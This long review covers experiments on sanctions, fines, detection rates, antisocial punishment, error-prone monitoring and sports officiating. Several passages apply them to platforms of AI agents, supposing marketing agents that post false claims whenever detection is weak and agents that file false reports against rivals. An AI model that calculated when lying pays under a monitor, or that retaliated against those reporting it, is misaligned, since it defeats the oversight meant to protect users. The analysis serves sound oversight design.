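In an influential 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose whether to play under sanctions. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023) repeated the experiment in seven European countries with 1,008 participants, twelve times the original number.

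Twelve players play 30 rounds, and at the start of each round every player joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them. Each group then plays its own public goods game with the usual 20 tokens per player and multiplier of 1.6. Afterwards everyone receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group may spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either adds one token to another member's earnings or removes three. If nobody spends tokens on sanctions, a player earns 40 tokens a round when nobody contributes and 52 when everyone contributes fully.

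In the original experiment, only 37% of the players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They earned 39.2 tokens on average, compared with 44.3 in the other group. Players saw the average results of both groups before each new choice, and they gradually moved to the group with sanctions. By the last round 93% were in that group, where they contributed 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4 on average. The few in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

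In all seven replications, members of the sanctioning group contributed far more in the last round than players outside it, and five replications met every criterion that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the sanctioning group. Valencia met the criteria even though members of its sanctioning group contributed only 10.7 tokens on average.

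Depending on the laboratory, between 16% and 30% of high contributors in the sanctioning group punished low contributors. Most of the others left the expense of punishing to them, as the theory predicts, but there were enough punishers to sustain cooperation.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of punishment, because the sanctioning group could also give rewards and because its members chose to join, which people who intended to cooperate may have had more reason to do. The experiment is more informative about competition between platforms. A strict platform could lose users in its first weeks, while its sanctions are still costly and its lenient rival looks more profitable, and then win them back if they can compare results on the two platforms.

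### Mild and severe penalties from a central authority

In peer punishment, the players decide how severe a penalty is and how likely it is. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, fixed both in advance. They put 102 students into groups of three and told them to contribute all 20 of their points to the pot. Anyone who contributed less was always fined. Each point in the pot returned half a point to every player, so someone who kept all 20 gained 10. A fine of 14 made this unprofitable, while a fine of 4 still left the free-rider 6 points ahead.

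For 42 of the students, the experimenters imposed the fines. The other 60 decided by majority vote in their groups whether to have a fine. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment.

| Fine | Imposed | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The large fine worked whether it was imposed on the group or accepted by it. The small fine had no statistically significant effect when it was imposed, even though every violator paid it. Becker's condition predicts this, because the fine was smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. But 58% of players whose group had accepted the small fine contributed everything, although each would have earned more by paying the fine.

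One possible explanation is that groups with more cooperative members were more likely to accept the fine. Tyran and Feld could check this because they had asked each player how much they would contribute under every possible result of the vote. Players on both sides contributed much more if the small fine passed. Those who voted for it contributed 62% of their points if it passed and 17% if it failed, while those who voted against it contributed 68% and 23%.

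Tyran and Feld found that it did so by changing what players expected of one another. Players expected the other two members of their group to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither supported the fine, and about 95% if both did. Players who expected more from others contributed more themselves.

That optimism might not last long. The game had only one round, and 42% of the players under an accepted small fine broke the rule. In a longer game, players who complied because they expected others to do the same would have learned that many did not. The experiment therefore shows that a weak penalty can get compliance started, but not whether the norm would later erode.

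Telling people that others comply may also not be enough to make them comply. Traxler's *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* describes an Austrian field experiment in which people suspected of evading television licence fees received different letters. A warning about legal and financial consequences significantly increased compliance, but an appeal to morals and a statement that most people paid did not.

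Two other experiments support the idea that people obey an authority more readily when they have chosen it. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) ran a public goods game with 1,543 farmers from 50 Ugandan producer cooperatives, in which one participant could act as a monitor and penalise the others. Central sanctions increased cooperation, and the farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen by lottery. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) let groups vote between central fines, peer punishment and no sanctions. Groups chose peer punishment surprisingly often, and their votes depended on how much the central system cost to run. Peer punishment was more effective when groups had voted for it, and so were fines too small to deter.

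In Tyran and Feld's experiment, voting on a rule increased compliance because people took the vote as evidence of how others would behave. Letting AI agents vote on their platform's rules would therefore do little to increase compliance among agents that don't adjust to what they expect of their rivals, or whose rivals profit from voting for a rule and then breaking it.

### Certainty compared with severity

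Tyran and Feld varied the size of the fine and kept detection certain, so their results can't show whether a larger fine deters more than a more likely one. To compare them, an experimenter has to raise the probability of a fine in one condition and its size in another, so that the average loss rises by the same amount. Lana Friesen did this in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) and found that the larger fine deterred more. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk behave this way.

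By contrast, Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found consistent evidence that a higher risk of being caught deters crime, but little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences does.

Differences between the laboratory and real crime partly reconcile the two findings. Laboratory participants read the exact probability and size of the fine and pay any fine within the hour, whereas a burglar may not know the sentence for burglary, and the extra years of a longer sentence are far in the future. Being caught also has consequences beyond the sentence, such as losing a job, so a higher risk of arrest puts more at stake than a higher risk of a fine in an experiment. Crime research also measures changes from particular starting levels, and adding five years to a twenty-year sentence is a different test from raising a small fine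 to a moderate one.

Which finding applies to an AI agent may depend on how it learns about penalties. If its instructions state the probability and size of each penalty, its situation resembles the laboratory. If it has only its own recent experience to go on, it may not notice rare penalties. Suppose one platform detects 2% of false posts and deducts 250 votes for each, while another detects 50% and deducts 10. The average penalty per false post is 5 votes on both platforms. Ye and Steinhardt's agents remembered only five rounds. An agent with that memory that lied every round would remember at least one penalty about 97% of the time on the second platform, but less than 10% of the time on the first.

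### When a fine makes things worse

The best-known evidence that a weak penalty can be worse than none comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

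Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level, and stayed there after the centres abolished the fine in week 17. There was no comparable change at the four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini's title gives one explanation. Parents had felt that they were imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Their second explanation, which doesn't require a change in moral feeling, is that parents learned from the small fine that the consequences of lateness were mild. Before the fine, they didn't know what a centre would do to someone who was often late, and it might have expelled the child. Either explanation can account for why lateness remained high after the fine was removed, since parents couldn't unlearn the new attitude or the new information.

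The study is convincing about those centres, but it is a narrow basis for a general rule because it covered only ten centres in one city. It also tested a single, very small fine, so it can't show how large a fine would have had to be to deter people. Later evidence from video rental shops complicates the idea that people treat fines as prices. Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues reported in 2012 that customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time, and that larger fees had a stronger effect, although the effect faded quickly.

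In Tyran and Feld's experiment, contributions were slightly higher with an imposed fine of 4 points than with none, so the small fine did not backfire there either. The result may differ from Haifa's because most parents in Haifa already arrived on time without a fine, so there was more voluntary compliance to lose. Tyran and Feld's students contributed only 30% of their points without a fine. If this explanation is right, small penalties are most dangerous where agents already follow a rule for other reasons, or where the consequences of breaking it were previously left vague. For example, a platform that replaces an unspecified threat of removal with a modest surcharge for misleading posts could end up with more of them, just as the day-care centres ended up with more late parents.

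The effect of a penalty can also depend on who profits from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) found that people cooperated less when the punisher was paid for punishing, whereas the inspection game predicts fewer violations when the overseer keeps the fines. In the paper's first experiment, with 950 participants, one player received $20 and could keep it or share it equally with a second player. A third player could then deduct $5 or $10 from the first, depending on the condition, whether or not the first had shared. Some of the third players received a bonus for making the deduction.

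One plausible reason is that people expect a paid punisher to punish them whether or not they cooperate, which removes the deterrent. Stigler made a similar argument about punishing the innocent. An overseer that earns money from fines may need to show that it doesn't fine the innocent, or the extra inspections will deter less than the inspection game predicts.

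## Experiments on inconsistent punishment and the spread of rule-breaking

Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, as Stigler argued. In experiments, people sometimes punish cooperators, out of spite or by mistake. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments aimed most of their punishment at free-riders, but players in other places have behaved differently.

### Punishing cooperators

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the public goods game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Punishment counted as antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the two cities with the least antisocial punishment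 and the two with the most.

| City | Antisocial punishment | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Least | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Second least | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Athens | Second most | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | Most | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Players who had contributed less than average usually gave more after being punished, but they responded much less in cities where antisocial punishment was common. One explanation is that giving more did little to protect them from punishment there.

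The experiment shows that the same power to punish can have very different effects in different populations. It doesn't prove that antisocial punishment, meaning the punishment of cooperators, caused the low contributions. In cities where participants later punished cooperators heavily, contributions were already lower in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so mistrust may have caused both the low contributions and the punishment. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, but this is also a correlation.

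Revenge probably explains much of this behavior. Players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it, and players who had received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Some players may also punish others before being punished themselves. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) ran a game with many possible punishment stages and found no antisocial punishment in the first stage. They concluded that most antisocial punishment in ordinary one-stage experiments is advance retaliation against people the punisher expects to be punished by. A dishonest agent on a platform has a similar reason to file false reports against the honest rivals most likely to report it.

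### Counter-punishment and feuds

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate against those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports an experiment in which 36 students played in groups that changed every round. In the last round, they contributed an average of 1.8 out of 20 tokens without punishment and 3.1 with both punishment and counter-punishment. In a control session, 12 students who could punish but not counter-punish contributed an average of 9.3 tokens in the last round.

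The students imposed 136 of a possible 1,080 sanctions. The targets retaliated against about a quarter of them, and only 13% of the retaliations were harsher than the original punishment. Escalation followed only 3–4% of sanctions, although the rules allowed just one reply per round. The main damage came from the fear of retaliation, which left free-riders largely unpunished.

Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann later let players retaliate against each other for as long as they liked. As *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* recounts, long feuds were still rare because players adopted strategies to avoid them. When players kept the same identification numbers from round to round, which let them carry grudges forward, they became much less willing to punish. Cooperation and earnings then declined, which a count of feuds alone would not have shown.

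*I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) found few vendettas between pairs of players in a prisoner's dilemma but frequent retaliation in a public goods game, especially when the first punishment was unjustified or ambiguous. Inconsistent punishment can therefore cause escalation where a clearly deserved penalty would not.

Communication seems to offset the threat of retaliation. In experiments by Andrighetto and colleagues, groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not players could retaliate. But *Punishment*, a review of the field, notes that most of the evidence that peer punishment works comes from games without retaliation, and that a meta-analysis of 18 societies found signs of publication bias towards positive results. The high contributions in the standard experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well agents will cooperate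 when they can identify and harm whoever reports them.

### Punishing on inaccurate information

Players can also punish cooperators by mistake. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 students in Bonn play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received a separate signal of what every other player had contributed. Depending on the condition, the signal was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong number between 0 and 20. Players knew how accurate the signals were.

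The table includes a comparison group from the earlier 16-city study, whose players saw accurate reports of contributions and could not punish. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players realised, after subtracting the cost of punishment.

| Signals correct | Punishment | Average contribution | Gain realised, rounds 1–5 | Gain realised, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
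| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

Players whose signals were 90% accurate contributed almost as much as players with perfect signals, but they were no longer clearly better off than players who couldn't punish. With 50% accuracy, they were far worse off. Inaccurate signals had almost no effect on contributions when there was no punishment, so the harm came from how players used the signals to punish.

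Players punished on 13% of occasions when signals were perfect and on 25% when signals were right half the time, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected doubt to make them more reluctant to punish. The average punishment fell from 2.2 points to 1.8, but not by enough to offset the increase in frequency. Any wrong signal about a player who contributed all 20 tokens understated the contribution, so in the least accurate condition about half of the signals about full contributors made them look like free-riders.

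Players responded to punishment in much the same way whether or not the signals were accurate. Punished players who had given less than average raised their contributions, while those who had given the average or more cut theirs. As the signals became less accurate, more of the punishment led players to cut their contributions. The researchers conclude that rules should require good evidence before allowing a sanction, and that a small penalty on weak evidence is a bad compromise.

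Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested whether heavier penalties can make up for an overseer's poor information. The 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three, and in each round a player contributed either all 20 tokens or none. In half of the conditions, the public record had a 10% chance of listing a contributor as a non-contributor, but it never listed a non-contributor as a contributor. Each point of regular punishment removed three tokens from the target, and each point of strong punishment removed six. A player earned 20 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did.

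| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Stronger punishment raised both contributions and earnings when the record was accurate. When the record contained errors, regular punishment left players with less than the 20 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Cooperation added 4.8 tokens per player in each round, but punishment destroyed about 5.7. In a regression, these earnings were significantly lower than those of groups that couldn't punish, but a simpler comparison of group averages showed no significant difference. Strong punishment raised the gain from cooperation to 8 tokens but still destroyed 4.5, so earnings returned only to about the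 level of groups that couldn't punish.

Harsher penalties restored most of the compliance but little of the benefit. In a group of three where everyone contributes, a 10% error rate still produces at least one apparent free-rider in 27% of rounds. A heavier penalty cannot reduce that number, and it increases the loss from each mistake. Contributors punished because of a false record also became less likely to contribute in the next round.

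A platform that cares only about compliance might accept this trade. It may also lose less than the players did, because fines that it collects and redistributes don't destroy value the way punishment points do. But honest agents would still pay the mistaken fines, and might leave.

### Uncertainty about the enforcement regime

Uncertainty can have the opposite effect when only rule-breakers face it. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked 125 participants to choose repeatedly between speeding and driving legally. Legal driving paid $0.60, and speeding paid $1.00 minus any fine. Under one regime, a speeder had a one-in-three chance of a $0.90 fine, and under the other, a two-in-three chance of a $0.45 fine, so speeding paid $0.70 on average under both. Participants still sped significantly less when they knew only that the two regimes were equally likely than when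 they knew which one applied.

The uncertain rounds always came first, so some of the later speeding might have come from experience, but there was almost no trend within each block of ten rounds. Participants could vote on the regime, and they were much more likely to speed when their preferred regime won. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a vote for a fine signalled an intention to cooperate, but here a would-be speeder could vote for whichever gamble looked more attractive.

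Uncertainty about the size of a penalty can also reduce rule-breaking. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, participants lied less when they received only partial information about the possible fines, in particular the minimum, than when they received all of it.

But uncertainty doesn't always make people more cautious. In another experiment, some participants played police officers who divided their monitoring between two roads, and others played drivers who chose whether to speed. When the officers hid the split, drivers tended to be cautious if total monitoring was high and to take more risks if it was low. Hiding the details of monitoring may therefore discourage rule-breaking when an overseer is known to be strict but encourage it when the overseer is known to be lenient.

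Whether varying enforcement deters rule-breaking depends on what the agents know and how strong enforcement is on average. Suppose again that a marketing agent wins 8 votes with a false claim and loses 20 if caught, so lying gains votes on average whenever the detection rate is below 40%. The platform can check at a steady rate or announce that it will alternate between busy and idle weeks of checking.

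| Average detection rate | Steady checking | Announced alternation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | The agent always lies | 60% and 0%: it lies every other week |
| 50% | The agent never lies | 100% and 0%: it lies every other week |

Announced crackdowns help an overseer whose average effort is too weak to deter rule-breaking, but they hurt one whose average effort is already sufficient. If the platform keeps the crackdown schedule secret, an agent that considers only the average rate of checking behaves as it would under steady checking. An agent that dislikes uncertainty may comply even at 30%, as the speeding experiment suggests some people would. None of this helps if agents are also unsure whether the overseer will punish honest agents.

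### Conditional cooperation

Violations can also spread because people adjust to one another, even when the penalties don't change. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would put into a shared pot for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Since each student answered for every possible average, any differences among a student's answers must have been reactions to the others' contributions.

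A single free-rider can drive down contributions in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose three players begin by contributing 12 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. Each of the three sees that the others gave 8 on average, and gives 8 in the next round. The average they see then falls to 5.3, and they match that. Their contributions fall by a third every round, reaching 2.4 in the fifth. The three give less because they won't give more than the others do, not because they have become greedier or learned anything about the chance of a penalty.

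Punishing free-riders early could stop the decline in cooperation. In the experiments of Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), free-riding spread when groups could punish but did not, while successful groups seemed to share an understanding from the start of when and how to punish. Because the groups chose whether to punish, this is weaker evidence about the effect of leniency than an experiment that imposed it on some groups.

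Small language models may lack this mechanism. The models Teo tested kept their contributions steady, which he attributes to their not revising their beliefs about the other players during a game. Such models would not lower their contributions in response to a free-rider, but they might not respond to a rival's improvement either. The models came from a single family and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier agents.

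### Visible disorder

Conditional cooperators respond to violations of the same norm. In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg tested whether seeing one norm broken encourages people to break another. In one of six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, they attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. 33% of cyclists littered with the flyer when the walls were clean, and 69% did when the walls were covered in graffiti. In another experiment, an envelope visibly containing a €5 note stuck out of a mailbox. 13% of passersby stole it when the mailbox was clean, and 27% did when it had graffiti.

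These experiments test causation because the researchers created the disorder themselves. But they changed the whole setting at once instead of assigning each passer-by at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker (2014) criticised the methods and statistics of later work by the same group in *Broken Windows, Mediocre Methods, and Substandard Statistics*. In *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring (2015) found in three field experiments that violations spread from one norm to another, but only when the new violation had little at stake. The evidence is therefore weaker for theft than for littering.

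*The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, a later paper from the Groningen group, proposes that disorder spreads because it weakens people's general goal of behaving appropriately. People might also break rules because they see others' violations and infer that they won be punished either, or because they copy what others seem to do, but the paper argues that neither explains why graffiti should lead to littering. Expecting to go unpunished could still explain it, since someone could take graffiti as a sign that nobody watches the alley at all. If so, convincing evidence of monitoring should stop the spread even while old violations remain visible. If disorder instead weakens the motive to behave well, the overseer also has to remove the signs of past violations.

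In the early 1980s, James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed broken windows theory, the larger claim that minor disorder in a neighborhood eventually leads to serious crime. The evidence for it is harder to interpret. The systematic review *Disorder policing to reduce crime* notes that studies can confuse measures of disorder with measures of crime. *‘Broken hospital windows’* cites Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush's objection that how much disorder people perceive depends partly on context and cultural stereotypes.

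*Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) looked for a similar link between rule-breaking in a society and the honesty of individuals. In 23 countries, 2,568 young people rolled a die in private and received money according to the number they reported. Participants inflated their reports more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. The data on those violations came from 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed to them, so their own dishonesty is unlikely to explain the link. But countries also differ in wealth, schooling and many other ways, so the study can't show that exposure to violations made people less honest.

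### Which results apply to an overseer

Antisocial punishment and feuds arise in peer punishment because the punishers are also players, with their own shortfalls to defend and earnings that others can attack. An overseer has neither, unless it also competes or agents can retaliate against it. Even without an outside overseer, it can help to take punishment decisions away from individual players. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups cooperated and earned more when they decided on punishment democratically than when individuals punished on their own, mainly because there was less antisocial punishment. This improvement occurred with both accurate and inaccurate information. Players seem to value protection from antisocial punishment. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*,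 found that the popularity of a central authority depended on how well players could observe contributions and on whether cooperators were safe from punishment.

The experiments on inaccurate information used peer punishment. An overseer can make the same mistakes, though it may handle doubt better than peers do. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game in which players could take money from others, and found that third parties considered the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to punish. Potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction, which is another reason to improve detection before raising penalties.

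The speeding experiments directly concern oversight because a central authority set both the fines and the probabilities. Conditional cooperation and visible disorder are ways agents influence one another, but an overseer affects both through the violations it leaves in view. On a platform where agents read their rivals' posts, deleting a false post removes an example that others might copy, even if its author is never penalized.

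## Referees and fouls in professional and college sport

Researchers who study sport cannot see every unpunished violation, as laboratory experimenters can, but they can observe determined competitors playing for real money under fixed rules, and leagues record every penalty. Leagues also sometimes change the number or position of their officials for reasons unrelated to the players' behavior, so researchers can compare similar games under weaker and stronger oversight.

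The main difficulty is that the records contain only the fouls that officials called. If officials never call a foul by mistake, then

fouls called = fouls committed × detection rate

Suppose two teams commit 40 fouls a game and a single referee detects half of them. The table shows what might happen if a second referee raises the detection rate to 75%.

| Situation | Fouls committed | Detection rate | Fouls called |
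|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Two referees, players don't react | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Two referees, players foul 20% less | 32 | 75% | 24 |
| Two referees, players foul 40% less | 24 | 75% | 18 |

In the third row, calls rise by a fifth even though players commit a fifth fewer fouls. Calls would fall only if players cut their fouls by more than a third. So if calls rise after a league adds an official, the extra official may have deterred many fouls or none, while a fall in calls is fairly strong evidence of deterrence. Counts of flagged violations on a platform of AI agents have the same weakness, because a monitor that misses more violations also reports fewer.

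### A third official in college basketball

*Crime on the Court* (1984), the first well-known study, found that fouls fell when a college basketball league added a third official. Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison analysed tournament games in the Atlantic Coast Conference from 1954 to 1983, which averaged about 52 fouls each. The conference switched from two officials to three in 1979. After adjusting for scoring, shooting accuracy, experience and other factors, McCormick and Tollison estimated that the change reduced the number of fouls called by 34%. If the third official also raised the detection rate by a tenth, players must have committed 40% fewer fouls.

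The 34% estimate was wrong. *Criminals on the Field* (Janhuba and Čechová, 2017) reports that Hutchinson and Yates found a coding mistake in the data in 2007. McCormick and Tollison published corrected results the same year, which still supported deterrence.

Even a correct estimate would have been open to other explanations. Only the later tournaments used three officials, so any other change in the game around 1979 could have affected the result. Three officials may also make fewer mistaken calls than two, which would lower the foul count without any change in the players' behavior. McCormick and Tollison took a fall in upsets as a sign that officiating had improved, although the coding mistake may have affected that result too.

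### Hockey's two-referee experiment

The National Hockey League (NHL) ran something much closer to a controlled experiment. Until 1998, one referee called all the penalties in each game. In the 1998–99 season, the league added a second referee to 20 of each team's games, which it chose essentially at random. It increased the number to at least 50 games per team in 1999–2000 and has used two referees in every game since.

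Hockey penalties put a team at a significant disadvantage. A player leaves the ice for up to two minutes for a minor foul and five minutes for a major one, usually leaving the team a player short. *Biased Impartiality Among National Hockey League Referees* (Lopez and Snyder, 2013) reports that teams scored on 17% of their opportunities with an extra player in the 2011–12 season, in a sport where the winner typically scores three or four goals.

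Economists who analysed the experiment reached different conclusions about deterrence. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, used the 1998–99 season and found little evidence that players committed fewer fouls with two referees. But the second referee had hardly changed the probability of punishment, so Levitt concluded that the experiment was of limited use for testing deterrence. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, used the 1999–2000 season and estimated the number of fouls committed separately from the number of penalties called. They found that the second referee increased enforcement but did not significantly deter players. Depken and Wilson (2004), in *Wherein Lies the Benefit of the Second Referee in the NHL?*, used both seasons and found less fighting, fewer penalty minutes and better scoring. (Janhuba and Čechová place Levitt's data in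 1999–2000, but Levitt's own abstract gives 1998–99.)

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. *Learning to Play Nice* (Ahn, Janssen and colleagues, 2005) summarises the earlier studies as finding more minor penalties and slightly fewer major ones when there were two referees. A fight normally sends two players off for five minutes each, so one fewer fight offsets the penalty minutes from five extra minor penalties. Total penalty minutes can therefore fall even when referees catch more small fouls.

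Even a single referee rarely misses a fight, so a drop in fighting penalties probably means that players fought less. Ahn and colleagues suggest that players had less to avenge because fewer fouls went unpunished with two referees. If so, the second referee reduced escalation without deterring the minor fouls that provoke it. The researchers did not test this explanation by tracing fights back to missed fouls.

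The studies also differ in how well they could test deterrence. Levitt's result is not evidence against Becker's condition, which predicts no change in offending if the certainty of punishment barely changes. Heckelman and Yates's result is more informative because enforcement did increase, but a moderate increase can still be too small to matter. In a model by Ahn and colleagues, an unpunished foul raises a team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and a foul that the referee catches lowers it by 10. Without retaliation, the team gains by fouling whenever the detection rate is below two thirds. If a second referee raised the rate from 40% to 50%, the team would foul just as often and receive 25% more penalties.

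Another limitation is that these studies compared games within the same one or two seasons. Teams had much the same players whether one referee or two were on the ice, and players could not easily change long-standing habits for a single game. Ahn and colleagues therefore looked at a longer period and found that penalty time fell from about 20 minutes per team per game in 1994–95 to about 15 in 2002–03.

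They attribute much of this fall to teams' use of "goons", players whose main job is to fight opponents who attack their teammates. With a second referee, officials punish more of the attacks, so teams need goons less. Officials also catch more of the retaliation, so using goons hurts the team more. Ahn and colleagues gave each player a goon score by dividing penalty minutes by one plus the player's total goals and assists. The average score fell by about one point between the three seasons before the experiment and the two seasons of the experiment, when most players had scores below three. In 1995–96, players with scores of ten or more received almost the same percentage pay raises as everyone else, but their raises were 16 percentage points smaller in 2000–01 and 9 points smaller in 2001–02.

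Ahn and colleagues conclude that teams changed which players they used, while individual players did not change their behavior. Firms that run AI agents could respond in the same way, by replacing an agent that ignores penalties if they find that a less aggressive one earns more.

The long-run evidence is weaker than the experiment, because every NHL game after 2000 had two referees, leaving no one-referee games for comparison. The gap in raises had already reached 7 points in 1997–98, before the experiment began, and the difference was statistically significant only for wingers. Craig Depken, Peter Groothuis and Mark Strazicich, who studied hockey fights from 1957 to 2013, attributed the changes in fighting mostly to shifting norms within the sport rather than new rules. The second referee may have sped up a decline that was already under way.

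### An eighth official in college football

In American football, each official watches a particular part of the field, so the location of foul calls offers another way to separate detection from deterrence. If adding an official only increases detection, calls should rise in that official's area and nowhere else.

One conference in college football's top division expanded its crews from seven officials to eight in 2013, three more did so in 2014 and the rest followed in 2015. The new official stands behind the attacking team. Janhuba and Čechová analysed 148,097 plays from 1,011 games in the 2014 and 2015 seasons. With seven officials, the crew penalised the attacking team on 2.15% of plays. In 2015, with eight officials, the rate was 21% higher. Penalties against the defending team did not change significantly, nor did penalties for a type of attacking foul that happens far from the new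 official.

Calls for holding, in which an attacking player illegally grabs a defender, rose by about 17%. Janhuba and Čechová expected better detection to do little to deter this foul. Coaches often tell players to hold a defender rather than let him reach the quarterback, the team's most important player, because losing 10 yards is better than losing the quarterback to injury. If holding is worthwhile even when the penalty is certain, better detection will lead to more calls without reducing the number of fouls.

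The evidence of deterrence is less convincing. Among the 25 teams with the best attacks, holding calls fell by 0.8 percentage points with eight officials in 2014, while other teams showed no such fall. Janhuba and Čechová infer that skilled teams can adapt, but the difference for the best teams was smaller in 2015 and no longer statistically significant. Calls for roughing the passer, a heavily penalised foul against the quarterback, were more frequent with eight officials in 2014 but not in 2015, which they interpret as deterrence taking effect between the seasons. But the increase was not significant when they analysed 2014 alone. Officials call this foul on only about 0.3% of passing plays, so chance could easily explain the pattern.

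During the 2014 season, holding calls in games with eight officials tended to rise week by week relative to games with seven. The officiating crews' experience did not explain the trend. Janhuba and Čechová suggest that players initially held less because they feared the new official, and that coaches then told them to carry on as before. If this is right, the deterrent effect wore off within months as teams learned that they could tolerate the penalties. In hockey, by contrast, any deterrent effect seems to have taken years to appear. A short trial of a stricter overseer could therefore overstate or understate its lasting effect.

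The 2015 estimates may also reflect other changes between seasons, because every game that season had eight officials and Janhuba and Čechová had to compare it with the previous season. Penalties had been declining before 2014, which suggests the estimates are, if anything, too low.

Recorded fouls can shift even when the number of officials stays the same. In 2010 the National Football League moved one official to a new position to protect officials from injury. *Identifying Changes In The Spatial Distribution Of Crime* found that calls for holding by the attacking team then rose by about 20%. According to Janhuba and Čechová, the official moved from behind the defending team to behind the attacking team, and penalties against the defending team fell by 17%. Someone who saw only the penalty records might have concluded that defenders were committing fewer fouls.

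### Evening up the calls

Officials can also be lenient about fouls they have seen. In *Officiating bias* (2009), Kyle Anderson and David Pierce studied 365 college basketball games from the 2004–05 season and found that officials were more likely to call the next foul on the team with fewer fouls so far. Hosick's *Study* (2009) reports that when the home team had at least three more fouls than the visitors, the next call went against the visitors more than 60% of the time. At a gap of five fouls, the figure was 69%. The pattern also held on neutral courts, so pressure from a home crowd can't fully explain it. Deliberate fouls by trailing teams late in a game can't explain it either, because, according to *Officiating patterns reward aggressive play*, Anderson and Pierce counted only first-half calls.

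Noecker and Roback (2012) reanalysed the data in *New Insights on the Tendency of NCAA Basketball Officials to Even Out* and found a stronger effect. In the original analysis, each extra foul in the gap between the teams shifted the odds of the next call by 12.5% towards the team with fewer fouls. The shift was 19.9% in their model, which allows for some teams being more prone to fouls than others. If the two teams start with equal chances of being called for the next foul, a five-foul gap raises the chance for the team with fewer fouls to about 71%.

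Players' own caution could explain some of this pattern. Basketball has extra penalties for repeated fouls, so a team that has already committed many has good reason to be careful. But in data from 2009–10, Noecker and Roback found that the foul gap had more influence on offensive fouls, which are more subjective, than on other kinds. This suggests that the officials' discretion is at least partly responsible.

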